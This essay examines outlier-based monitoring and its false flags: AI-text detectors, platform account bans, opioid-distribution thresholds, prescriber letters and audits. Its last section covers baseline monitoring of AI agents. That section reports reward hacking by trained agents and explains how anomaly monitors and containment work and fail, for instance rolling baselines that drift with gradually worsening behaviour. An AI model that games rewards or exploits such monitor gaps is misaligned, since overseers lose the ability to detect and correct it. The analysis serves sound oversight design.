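Google made a similar mistake in November 2026, when a developer called Noah lost access to his Google account while trying to verify his identity for one of the company's AI coding tools. Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*, reports that Noah attributed the suspension to a long period of inactivity followed by the start of a free trial. If he was right, the account was flagged for a change from its own past behavior, which a hijacker might also cause. Google confirmed that its systems for detecting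 hijacking and abuse had made a mistake, and said the suspension had nothing to do with his use of AI.

Google restored the account within a day, but Noah had a post with millions of views and a reply from someone at Google DeepMind. Sharma (2026) points out in *A Google account ban just went viral* that most people have only the appeal form. Google also promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. This should help with suspected hijacking, because the real owner usually has the phone and the hijacker usually doesn't. It would help less in telling an honest user from a spammer, who may also have a working phone.

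### Writing that is too predictable

Some detectors of AI-written text look for writing that is unusually predictable. They feed the text to a language model, which estimates how likely each word was, given the words before it. (The models really work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If the *n* words had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

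If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the probabilities multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. Replacing the last word with a rarer word that has a probability of 1/100 raises the perplexity to about 6.3.

Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity, and a simple detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. Text by a person who writes plainly, repeats phrases or has a small vocabulary can fall below it too. People writing in a second language often have all three traits. Their essays can be honest outliers because they are more predictable than most human prose.

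*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. The detectors were almost always right on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity, meaning more predictable wording, than the other TOEFL essays, which supports the idea that predictability caused the false flags.

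The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age, topic and purpose as well as first language. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, later reported that the detector's false-flag rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which describes Turnitin's finding, adds that autistic people may face the same problem, although the evidence for this had been anecdotal.

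Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used a much larger collection: 135,389 academic documents by non-native English writers, each in its original form and as revised by a native-speaking editor. They calculated false-flag rates from the documents written between 2018 and 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write them. These are some of the results for the 13 detectors they tested:

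| Detector | What it uses | False-flag rate, original | False-flag rate, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Predictability of the words | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | Labelled examples | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | How the text's probability compares with alternatives | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Labelled examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two language models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

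All four detectors that relied on simple measures of predictability flagged nearly every document. Half of the documents had 950 words or more, so short length can't explain this. But Park and colleagues used the detectors' standard settings and had no comparison group of native writers. The near-100% rates may mean the thresholds were wrong for academic prose in general, and they don't measure how much writing in a second language adds to the risk of being flagged. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

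The effect of editing is easier to interpret because the author and subject stay the same. Human editing more than halved MAGE's false-flag rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter. A researcher who pays for help with her English could become more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector a journal uses.

Binoculars also uses perplexity, but it divides how surprising the text is to one model by how surprising another model's predictions are in the same places. A text about a routine subject may be predictable whoever writes it, and the division adjusts for this, somewhat as a doctor's prescribing figures can be adjusted for her patients. The low false-flag rate on human-written documents is encouraging, but a detector that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero, so those documents can't show how much AI text a detector catches.

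Different kinds of writing may need different thresholds. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested human text from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and found that a single threshold gave very different false-flag rates for each. It didn't test non-native writers, but concluded that such a group would need its own threshold and test. Its method can also withhold a verdict when the evidence is weak. However, if non-native speakers had a separate threshold, a student who used AI could benefit from claiming to be one.

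Students also have trouble answering a flag from these detectors. A plagiarism checker can point to the passage that a student supposedly copied, so a teacher can compare it with the essay. An AI detector usually gives only a label and a score. The perplexity score can't help a teacher decide who wrote the essay, though drafts, notes or a conversation about it can.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals are one of the few sources of public information about platforms' mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms that remove content, reduce its reach or suspend an account to give the user a reason. The reason must include the facts behind the decision and whether the platform used automation. Platforms other than small companies must also handle complaints free of charge and can't decide them by automated means alone. A user who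 loses can go to an independent dispute body or to court.

Platforms don't have to give reasons for restricting deceptive, high-volume commercial content. This exception makes sense for spam, since detailed explanations would help spammers avoid detection. It doesn't legally apply to honest advertisements, but the platform first decides whether they are deceptive, so an honest small business could be left without an explanation if the platform mistakes its burst of advertisements for spam.

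According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of company reports for the second half of 2025, gives a higher rate. Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed at least part of 17.7 million out of 45.3 million decisions, or 39%. The companies reported these figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of them. The figures also cover every kind of moderation, so they don't show how often flags for unusual behaviour were wrong.

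The share of appeals that succeed can be a poor measure of how often platforms penalise people wrongly, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those penalised. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are honest. If 60 honest users and 40 spammers appeal and the reviewers make no mistakes, the platform reverses 60% of the appealed decisions, even though only 10% of its suspensions were wrong. If most honest users give up while spammers appeal automatically, there might be 20 appeals from honest users and 380 from spammers, and the reversal rate would be 5%, half the true error rate.

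Reviewers also make mistakes, and a second automated check may repeat the first one's error. Some X users in the March wave said their appeals were rejected within seconds. Wallace cites a *Financial Times* report that by June 2026 large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Those averages could still hide a higher rate of wrongful flags for unusual accounts, so Meta would need to report results for those accounts separately.

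Independent review is especially difficult for suspended accounts. The DSA's dispute bodies have handled tens of thousands of eligible cases, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. One of these bodies, the Appeals Centre Europe, needs to see what a user did to judge whether a platform was right. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), covering April 2025 to March 2026, says that platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed in the vast majority of suspension cases. For a suspension over unusual activity, a reviewer would probably also need the activity logs and some idea of what the platform considers normal.

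## Deciding what a flag leads to

An appeal can restore people's accounts, but only after they have gone without them for a while. An organisation can prevent more of the harm by deciding in advance which actions it will take based on a flag alone.

Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a wrongdoer and *C* the harm of acting on an innocent person. On average, acting does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

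*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that stopping a wrongdoer completely is worth 1. A warning letter might achieve half of that and cause an innocent recipient a little worry, so *B* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.1. The cut-off is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 17%. Blocking a doctor's prescriptions stops a wrongdoer completely, so *B* is 1, but *C* might be 4 because an innocent doctor's patients lose their treatment. The cut-off is then 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

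In the earlier example, 31% of the monitor's flags were correct, which is enough to justify a letter but far too low to justify a block. For every 100 flags, letters would do 15.5 units of good and 6.9 of harm, while blocks would do 31 units of good and 276 of harm. The same calculation applies to a system that automatically isolates an AI agent for doing something unusual.

Passing the cut-off only means that an action is better than doing nothing. With these numbers, a block is not better than a letter until *p* reaches 89%. Investigating first may be better than either. Suppose an investigation always finds the truth and has a downside of 0.2 units per flag, including the burden on the person investigated. Investigating 100 flags and blocking only the 31 wrongdoers then gains 31 − 20 = 11 units, compared with 8.6 for letters. Real investigations make mistakes, which could easily cancel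 out this small advantage. If only 5% of flags were right, none of the three responses would be worthwhile.

The 31% is also an average over everyone the monitor flags. If the investigators already know that a flagged doctor works in a hospice, she is much less likely to be a wrongdoer, and even a letter may not be justified.

### When the law calls unusual orders suspicious

American pharmacies buy most of their drugs from wholesale distributors. A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires distributors of controlled drugs to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. Under the regulation, suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Rarity is therefore grounds for suspicion under the law, whether or not unusual orders are more common among dishonest pharmacies.

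Honest pharmacies do place unusual orders. The DEA acknowledges in its *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting* that a pharmacy may have to replace stock after looting. A pharmacy may also need more than usual because a nearby one has closed.

The leading case on what a distributor must do about such orders is *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017). In 2009 Masters paid $500,000 to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and then built a computer program to find them. Pillard explains that the program set a pharmacy's limit for each drug at its highest monthly total in the previous six months. It held the latest order if the pharmacy exceeded that limit in any 30-day period, ordered more often than in any of the six months, or departed from its usual timing.

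A rule like this holds many legitimate orders. If a pharmacy's monthly totals vary at random with no trend, the latest month's total will exceed each of the previous six one time in seven. A pharmacy that buys ten controlled drugs, with unrelated demand for each, has a 79% chance of exceeding at least one limit in a given month.

This would have been tolerable, because a hold was supposed to lead to a check. Masters' staff had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, verify the explanation independently, get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month and read its whole file. If everything was consistent with honest business, they could ship the order. Otherwise they had to refuse and report it.

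On hundreds of occasions, Masters' staff neither reported a held order nor carried out the check. They deleted held orders or reduced them until they no longer triggered a hold. They accepted explanations without checking them, and sometimes failed to report an order even after the pharmacy's answers had confirmed the suspicion. The DEA revoked the registration Masters needed to sell controlled drugs.

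Masters argued that a held order was only potentially suspicious until an employee had finished the check. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in June 2017. Pillard wrote for the court that it was reasonable to treat every held order as suspicious unless staff had dispelled the suspicion. Under the low standard the DEA had applied, slight or inconclusive evidence was enough for suspicion. A distributor could still ship a suspicious order after reporting and investigating it, if the drugs seemed unlikely to reach the black market.

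The ruling thus let distributors clear honest outliers, but made doing so risky. Analysis Group's *Making the Right Call*, a consultancy's article on the case, predicted that some distributors might find it safer to drop human review and report everything their software flagged. McKesson's experience gave them some reason to worry. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, a 2008 settlement with the DEA let McKesson, a distributor, ship potentially suspicious orders without reporting them if a detailed review found a legitimate purpose. Years later the DEA penalised McKesson for failing to report unusual orders.

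### Secret limits on what pharmacies can buy

In 2022 the three largest US distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), settled most of the opioid lawsuits that states and local governments had brought against them. The settlement requires each distributor to set a threshold for how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy may buy in a given period. Under the terms in *Injunctive Relief* (2022), the distributors set these thresholds mainly with statistical models that account for a pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of other pharmacies in the region. They may also compare the pharmacy with others that have a similar business, after verifying what that business is.

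These are sensible ways to choose peers, but the response to a flag is severe. The distributor must block and report any order that exceeds the threshold. Unlike Masters, it can't investigate a reported order and then ship it. It also must not tell a pharmacy what its threshold is, how the distributor calculated it, or that the pharmacy is approaching it.

AmerisourceBergen's *Injunctive Relief*, a question-and-answer page for pharmacies, explains that the company used to review flagged orders and then approve or cancel them. From July 2022 it automatically cancelled and reported every flagged order, and it expected its new algorithm to flag more. The company excluded pharmacies that serve only hospice or long-term care patients and are closed to the public, but an ordinary pharmacy that supplies people dying at home still has a threshold.

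Cardinal's description of its own system makes the severity harder to justify. Constable (2023), in *Cardinal Health’s Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP) Overview*, states that a reported order does not mean Cardinal suspects the drugs are being diverted. When it does suspect this, it suspends the pharmacy's access to all controlled drugs. Cardinal can therefore stop a pharmacy from getting a drug because of an order that does not make it suspect the pharmacy.

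A pharmacy can ask for a higher threshold. Cardinal requires a detailed explanation and 90 days of dispensing data. Its staff then correct errors in the data, look for warning signs, and check licences and law enforcement records. They may also interview the pharmacist or visit the pharmacy. These checks resemble the ones Masters was supposed to carry out, but they now happen after the distributor has cancelled the order.

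The delay can matter a great deal to patients. In *Current Controlled Substance Monitoring Programs Are Causing Patients Harm* (Pharmacy Times, 2023), Curtis Haas, the head of pharmacy at the University of Rochester Medical Center, writes that the center's main outpatient pharmacy reached its limit for clobazam, a drug used mostly for severe childhood epilepsy. Pharmacists had to warn parents that their children might have trouble getting it. Neurologists had been sending patients there because several other pharmacies had already reached their own limits. This pushed up the hospital pharmacy's orders, so the caps on the other pharmacies had helped make it an outlier. Raising its limit took several weeks.

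The medical centre also opened a surgical pharmacy in early 2023, and its distributor soon refused to ship the anaesthetic drugs midazolam, fentanyl and propofol. Haas couldn't find out how anyone had set a threshold for a pharmacy with almost no history.

Other pharmacists had similar trouble. Swetlitz (2023) reports in *Secret limits to stop ‘suspicious’ Xanax and Adderall orders* that one in New York State received 100 pills for attention deficit disorder from Cardinal in February 2023, down from about 3,700 the month before. Cardinal stopped sending any controlled drugs to a pharmacist in Salt Lake City after he reached his limit for fentanyl lozenges, and he had to turn away hundreds of patients. Another pharmacist bought double-strength painkillers for patients to cut in half. According to NCJA's summary of a *New York Times* report, distributors cancelled tens of thousands of orders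 in the settlement's first year.

This evidence comes largely from pharmacists who were unhappy with the system. Attention deficit drugs were also scarce at the time for other reasons, and the total number of cancelled orders may include some that were rightly cancelled. But without an estimate of the thresholds' precision, nobody can show that automatic blocking passes the cost rule either.

A strict response to a flag makes sense because drugs are hard to recover once a dishonest pharmacy has sold them, and because some distributors have been accomplices. HMP Global Learning Network's *Atlantic Biologicals Enters Deferred Prosecution Agreement* describes a wholesaler that admitted knowingly supplying pill mill pharmacies in Houston. Its NAS business sold them more than 14 million doses of opioids and drugs that strengthen opioids' effects. Distributors can also get into trouble over a single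 customer. In August 2026 a veterinary supplier agreed to pay $100,000 over allegations that it had failed to report a West Virginia vet's large oxycodone orders, according to DEA's *Global Veterinary Drug Distributor Agrees to $100,000 Settlement* (2026).

A former DEA lawyer told Swetlitz that keeping the limits secret stops pharmacies from arranging their orders to stay under them. But secrecy also keeps an honest pharmacist from anticipating a problem. The settlement could allow a warning that doesn't state the limit, such as a notice that a drug needs review before the next order. This would reveal some information, but a pharmacy already learns roughly where its limit is when the distributor cancels an order.

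The settlement's terms last ten years, so the thresholds remain in force in 2026. In a letter to pharmacy regulators, DEA (2026) explained that federal law does not require distributors to set thresholds and that the agency has no role in choosing them. It again advised distributors to check that their thresholds don't delay treatment with buprenorphine, an addiction medication.

The regulators were worried about buprenorphine because interrupting addiction treatment can be fatal. The *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025), from the national association of state pharmacy boards (NABP), calls for a faster review process for addiction drugs and for an investigation before a distributor withholds an order. It also recommends talks about reopening the settlement. In 2020 the DEA proposed a rule that would let a distributor investigate an unusual order for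 up to seven days and, if it resolved the suspicion, ship the order without reporting it. The DEA's list of notices from May to early October 2026 includes a July call for comments on suspicious orders but no final rule.

### Warning letters

A letter, at the other end of the scale, leaves the recipient free to carry on, so a false flag does little harm. But the letter is useful only if it changes what wrongdoers do. If it doesn't, *B* is zero and the cut-off rises to 100%.

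Adam Sacarny and colleagues tested this with Medicare in a randomised trial, published in 2016 as "Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect On Providers". The trial covered 1,525 doctors and other prescribers who had prescribed far more of the most tightly controlled drugs, including many opioids, than others in their specialty and state. Medicare sent about half of them a letter explaining how unusual their prescribing was. The researchers found no sign that the letters changed prescribing.

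Their next trial, on quetiapine, went better. Doctors often prescribe this antipsychotic for uses with little evidence behind them, such as insomnia, and it carries a higher risk of death for older people with dementia. In 2015 the researchers took the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine in Medicare and randomly divided them in half. One half received up to three letters telling them that their prescribing was high compared with their peers' and that Medicare was reviewing it. The other half received a letter about an unrelated Medicare rule.

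Doctors who got the warnings prescribed 11.1% fewer days of quetiapine than the others over nine months, and 15.6% fewer over two years. The drop was smaller for patients they were already treating, who received 3.9% fewer days from all their doctors combined.

The warnings also meant that some patients of honest outliers received less of a drug that was probably appropriate for them. Patients with a condition for which guidelines support the drug received 2.4% fewer days of it, compared with 5.9% fewer for the rest. However, the researchers found no increase in hospital visits or deaths. A later analysis of about 85,000 patients with dementia, published in 2024, also found no detectable worsening in their thinking, behaviour or survival.

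It is hard to tell why the quetiapine letters worked and the earlier ones didn't. The quetiapine letters were more forceful and Medicare repeated them, but they also concerned a different drug and went only to primary care doctors, who are easier to compare. The team planned another opioid trial that could have helped explain the difference. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2017) describes two versions of a letter to outliers, one about the dangers to patients and the other about consequences for the prescriber, each with two follow-ups. The entry lists the trial as withdrawn, so there are no results.

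Another kind of opioid letter did reduce prescribing. Jason Doctor and colleagues (2018) studied 861 prescribers in San Diego County whose patients had died of overdoses. A random half received a letter from the medical examiner telling them about the death. Over the next three months, they prescribed 9.7% less opioid medication than those who got no letter. Learning of a patient's death may persuade prescribers more than learning how they rank among their peers.

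### Who should judge, and what they must prove

Punishing someone requires much stronger evidence than sending them a letter. In *Ruan v. United States*, Xiulu Ruan, a doctor who ran a pain clinic in Alabama, had been sentenced to 21 years for prescribing outside the usual course of medicine. He argued that the jury should have had to consider whether he knew he was doing so.

The Supreme Court agreed and required prosecutors to prove this knowledge or intent beyond reasonable doubt once a defendant shows that he was authorised to prescribe. The government had suggested a weaker test, under which a doctor would be guilty if he hadn't made an objectively reasonable effort to follow medical standards. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, rejected that test but noted that the more unreasonable a doctor's claimed beliefs are, the easier it is for a jury to conclude that he didn't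 hold them.

How much a doctor's prescribing differs from her peers' can't establish what she knew. A warning letter is slightly better evidence, because a doctor who has received one can no longer claim to be unaware that her prescribing is unusual, but she may still sincerely believe it is right for her patients. Licensing boards and pharmacies don't have to meet the criminal standard, but they can also end a career or a patient's treatment.

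A reviewer from the same specialty is better able to tell whether an unusual practice has a medical reason. Tennessee's consultants came from the same profession as the prescribers they judged, but a profession includes many specialties. A dermatologist and a hospice doctor are both physicians, but the dermatologist is unlikely to know what doses a dying patient may need.

Specialists can also be lenient towards colleagues or competitors, and experts often disagree. Goldman reviewed the research in 1992 and found that doctors who judged the quality of the same care agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. It is safer to give each file to two specialists who work separately and don't know the doctor. Mixing in files from doctors the monitor didn't flag would keep the reviewers from assuming that every file contains a problem, and would show how often they find fault with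 ordinary work.

### Keeping a record of accepted explanations

Without a record of the first review, an honest outlier has to give the same explanation every time the monitor runs. Some American rules already require such records. Mondaq's *Prescribing/Dispensing Outside the Usual Course of Professional Practice* cites a 2021 DEA decision on pharmacists who see a warning sign about a prescription. They may still fill it, but they must first resolve the concern and write down how they did so. Under the opioid settlement, a distributor that raises a pharmacy's threshold when the pharmacy asks must record the reasons.

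The record should include how someone checked the explanation and how much unusual behaviour it covers. For the hospice doctor, it might state that 90% of her patients are in hospice care, that a reviewer confirmed this from enrolment records, and that this explains why up to 55% of her patients are on high doses. The monitor would then flag her again only if the share on high doses rose above 55% or the share in hospice care fell. A yearly check of the enrolment records would catch a change of job.

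Checking an explanation before recording it matters because otherwise anyone can get an exemption by inventing a story. Masters' staff often accepted whatever a pharmacy told them. A permanent exemption is also risky, since someone who was honest when she received it may not stay honest.

These records can also improve the monitor. If many doctors give the same verified explanation, its designers have probably left something out of the peer groups or the case-mix adjustment.

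### Random audits

To find out how often its flags are right and how many wrongdoers it misses, an organisation has to investigate some cases at random.

On the register of 10,000 doctors, the monitor with 31% precision raised about 144 flags. Thoroughly investigating 50 of them, picked at random, would be enough to estimate the precision to within about 10 percentage points and show that blocking every flagged doctor was a mistake.

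Misses take far more work to measure. Only five wrongdoers remain among the roughly 9,860 doctors the monitor didn't flag, so an audit of 200 of them has about a 10% chance of finding one. If it finds none, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the unflagged group contains fewer than about 150 wrongdoers.

Auditors can do better by auditing more heavily where they expect misses, provided they record each doctor's chance of selection. Suppose four of the five missed wrongdoers are among the 500 doctors closest to the threshold. An audit of 100 of those 500 has a 59% chance of finding at least one. Each wrongdoer found counts as five in the estimate, because the auditors checked only a fifth of the group. They still need a smaller random sample of everyone else, since some wrongdoers may look ordinary.

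CMS similarly checks a random sample of Medicare claims against medical records every year to estimate how much money Medicare pays out improperly. Most of the errors involve missing or inadequate documents, so the estimate doesn't measure fraud. For the same reason, an audit of doctors would be wrong to treat poor record-keeping as proof of dishonesty.

The drawback of random audits is that nearly everyone they examine is innocent. But they don't single out people for being unusual, and they give a dishonest doctor with average figures some reason to worry.

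### When honest outliers turn away unusual cases

People change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it. An honest outlier can usually lower her numbers by refusing the patients who make her unusual, and monitoring then does harm without ever flagging her.

The best-known evidence comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon might know that a patient was sicker than the adjustment accounted for, and operating on that patient would make the surgeon look worse.

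Dranove, Kessler and colleagues examined the effects in "Is More Information Better?" (2003), using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare older heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere. After the reports began, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than before, relative to the trend in other states. Their hospital spending in the year before the operation, a rough measure of illness, fell by about 4% to 5%. More people had the operation, but the increase was mostly among healthier patients. Costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes, including more heart failure and repeat heart attacks.

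Pennsylvania heart specialists described the same pressure in a survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996). Among surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Peterson and colleagues (1998) disputed this account for New York. They found that older heart-attack patients there had become more likely to get a bypass and that fewer New Yorkers were leaving the state for the operation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally.

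The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Death rates after surgery can fall because surgeons improve or because they avoid the patients most likely to die. The total number of operations can also rise while the very ill get fewer. Dranove and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by following everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. But their measure of illness was crude, and they covered only the first years after the reports began, so some of the damage may have been temporary. The studies therefore leave open whether the reports did more harm than good in the long run, but they give good reason to monitor the patients who go untreated.

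In 2006 New York tried a direct remedy: it began leaving some patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, out of its published results for angioplasty, a less invasive way to open arteries. Angioplasty for heart-attack patients in shock then increased more in New York than in comparison states. Excluding cases with a known reason for bad results can make doctors more willing to take them.

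Patients on long-term opioids also have trouble finding a doctor. Pooja Lagisetty and colleagues (2019) had callers pose as new patients who took opioids for chronic pain and needed a primary care doctor in Michigan. Of 194 clinics, 79 (41%) refused to take them. In a larger study, Lagisetty and colleagues (2021) called 452 clinics in nine states twice, giving a different reason each time for needing a new doctor. In both calls, 43% of the clinics said their doctors would not prescribe the opioids. Clinics were more willing to prescribe if the previous doctor had retired than if he had stopped prescribing for an unexplained reason, which may have made the patient look suspicious.

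These studies show that refusals are common, but they can't show that monitoring caused them, because they have no figures from before monitoring became widespread. Clinics may also refuse because they lack the staff or training to manage chronic pain, or because they believe long-term opioids do more harm than good. That belief has some support. In a trial of 240 patients with lasting back, hip or knee pain, Krebs and colleagues (2018) found that opioids improved daily functioning no more than other painkillers did. However, those patients were not already on long-term opioids, so the trial did not test the effects of taking someone off them.

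Researchers also disagree about whether reducing doses harms patients. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) followed about 114,000 Americans on stable high doses and found 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years after a dose reduction, compared with 5.5 without one. Doctors may reduce doses because a patient is already in trouble, which would exaggerate the difference. Larochelle and colleagues (2022) used insurance records to try to imitate a randomised trial and found a much smaller gap. Over 11 months, about 1.1% of patients whose doses were reduced overdosed, attempted suicide or died by suicide, compared with about 1.0% of those whose doses stayed the same.

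The link to monitoring is clearer for pharmacies. Under the settlement, distributors must watch for a high ratio of controlled to ordinary drugs, many cash payments, patients from outside the area and unusual formulations. NABP's task force described pharmacies adapting to each of these. Some refuse cash for addiction drugs or turn away people from outside the area. Others make patients transfer all their prescriptions, or order extra ordinary drugs to improve the ratio. Dishonest pharmacies can do most of this too, so the signs become less useful as well as more harmful. Pharmacy Times gives no figures on how common refusals are, but Haas says some pharmacies in his area won't take new patients who have chronic pain or are at the end of life.

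Task force members and pharmacists are not neutral observers, and nobody has counted the patients whom pharmacies turn away for this reason. A monitor's operators could look for the problem by tracking case mix over time. If doctors close to the threshold gradually lose their hospice patients while the number of people dying in the area stays the same, somebody should find out where those patients have gone.

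## Comparing AI agents with a baseline of normal behaviour

An AI agent's work can change far faster than a doctor's. The same agent might match invoices in the morning and move a database in the afternoon, so a sharp departure from its usual behaviour may mean only that somebody gave it a new job. Companies watch for such departures anyway, and unlike a medical board, they can keep a nearly complete record of what an agent did and can often run the same task again.

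### What a monitor can record

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps on one task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

*T* = {*I*, (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*r*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *o*ₙ)}

where *I* is the instruction and each of the *n* steps has a thought *r*, an action *a* and an observation *o*. If the instruction is to free up disk space, the first thought might be to look for large files, the first action a command that lists them, and the first observation the list itself. Many actions are tool calls, in which the agent asks another program to do something such as query a database or open a web page. A monitor can also record how long each step took and how many tokens the model wrote.

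The monitor then has to turn this record into something it can compare. It can count things, such as tool calls per hour, or use embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both methods lose information. For example, two runs might each contain 40 tool calls and 9,000 tokens, even though only one of them deleted the company's customer records.

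These measurements also need a baseline, which can come from the agent's own past behaviour, other agents, an already trusted model, or runs that ended well.

### A trusted model as the baseline

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested a trusted model as the baseline before agents built on language models were common. The agents in the study learned by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Some learned to raise the reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In one simulation, agents controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of the traffic. Larger models learned to stop the cars on the ramp, so traffic on the main road never had to slow down while the people on the ramp stayed stuck.

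To detect such agents, Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized model whose results were acceptable and treated it as trusted. At regular steps of a run, the detector worked out what the trusted model would have done in the unknown agent's situation, then measured how far apart the two were. One of their measures was the Hellinger distance. With a fixed set of possible actions, it is

distance = ½ × the sum over all actions of (√*p* − √*q*)²

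where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two models give to an action. Suppose the only actions are accelerating and braking. If the trusted model accelerates 90% of the time and the unknown agent 10% of the time, the distance is 0.4. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action.

The results varied widely between tasks. On one traffic task, a randomly chosen bad agent had an 89% chance of having a higher average distance than a randomly chosen acceptable one. On the task with the stopped cars, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. A detector that used the range of the distances instead of their average did better on that task, at 71%, but fell to 57% on another. Each of the three detectors that Pan and colleagues reported scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The tasks had only 10 to 23 agents each, so these percentages are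 rough.

Another of their simulations, in which agents set social distancing rules during an epidemic, explains part of the difficulty. Larger models tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues considered this bad because their true objective included the political cost of restricting people before an outbreak is visible. A government that cared only about health and the economy might have considered the same behaviour an improvement, even though it would have differed from the trusted model's behaviour by the same amount.

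The trusted model's results were also only moderate. An agent that does better must act differently from it at some point, so this kind of monitor can penalise an agent for performing well.

### The agent's own past

Commercial products mostly compare an agent with its own past behaviour. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, advises customers to collect measurements for two to four weeks before looking for anomalies. The measurements include how often the agent uses each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it needs, how often it passes a problem to a person and how many tasks it completes. Amazon's monitoring service then calculates a range of expected values and flags any measurement outside it.

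A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, recommends a separate baseline for each agent. It warns that generic thresholds raise false alarms or miss anomalies, because a coding agent normally behaves very differently from an agent that looks up documents. For a customer-support agent, a company might track outgoing emails and how often the agent retrieves other customers' data; for a coding agent, it might track the commands run.

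AWS recommends automatically isolating an agent within minutes if its deviation from the baseline passes a set level of severity. The system first saves a copy of the agent's memory, open sessions and unfinished operations. It then revokes the agent's permissions and alerts the processes that depend on it, so they can switch to a fallback. Staff can restore the agent later, and AWS suggests requiring more than one person to approve this. The argument for speed is that an agent that has gone wrong could otherwise keep working for hours before anyone looks at it.

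Isolating an agent is a drastic response to a statistical flag. Suppose a company's data agent makes ten times its usual number of database queries because it is closing the accounts at the end of the financial year. Isolating it would stop that work on the day the company needs it done. If the company measures an anomaly's severity by the size of the deviation, honest work can easily score as high as an attack.

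The first AWS page recommends a gentler scheme, with automated investigation for unusual performance, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation only for deviations that matter for security. The year-end agent would be safer under this scheme if someone classified its queries as merely unusual, but a sudden surge of database queries also looks like data theft. Neither page gives a false-flag rate, so a customer would have to measure one before deciding whether automatic isolation does more good than harm.

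Microsoft's identity service does something similar. It works out a baseline for each agent's normal activity and flags an agent that tries to reach resources it doesn't usually use. These flags feed into a risk level, and a policy that Microsoft manages automatically blocks high-risk agents. An honest agent with a new assignment often needs resources it has never used before, so the service will tend to flag it. Whether the service then blocks the agent depends on how much that flag adds to its risk level.

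### When the baseline goes stale

AWS warns that a baseline frozen when the agent starts work "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". For example, suppose an agent at first averages 1,000 tool calls a day, with a standard deviation of 50, and the monitor flags any day above 1,150. If honest use grows by 1% a week, the average reaches the threshold after 14 weeks, and by then the monitor flags half of all days. After 25 weeks it flags more than 99% of them.

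The usual remedy is to keep updating the baseline. AWS suggests a rolling window of a week for agents that developers are still changing, and a month or longer for stable ones. A short window keeps up with growth but soon drops older behaviour. If an agent closes the books once a month, a one-week window usually contains no earlier example, so the job looks new each time. A rolling baseline also shifts with an agent whose behaviour gradually gets worse, as it would with a doctor who adds a few suspicious patients each month.

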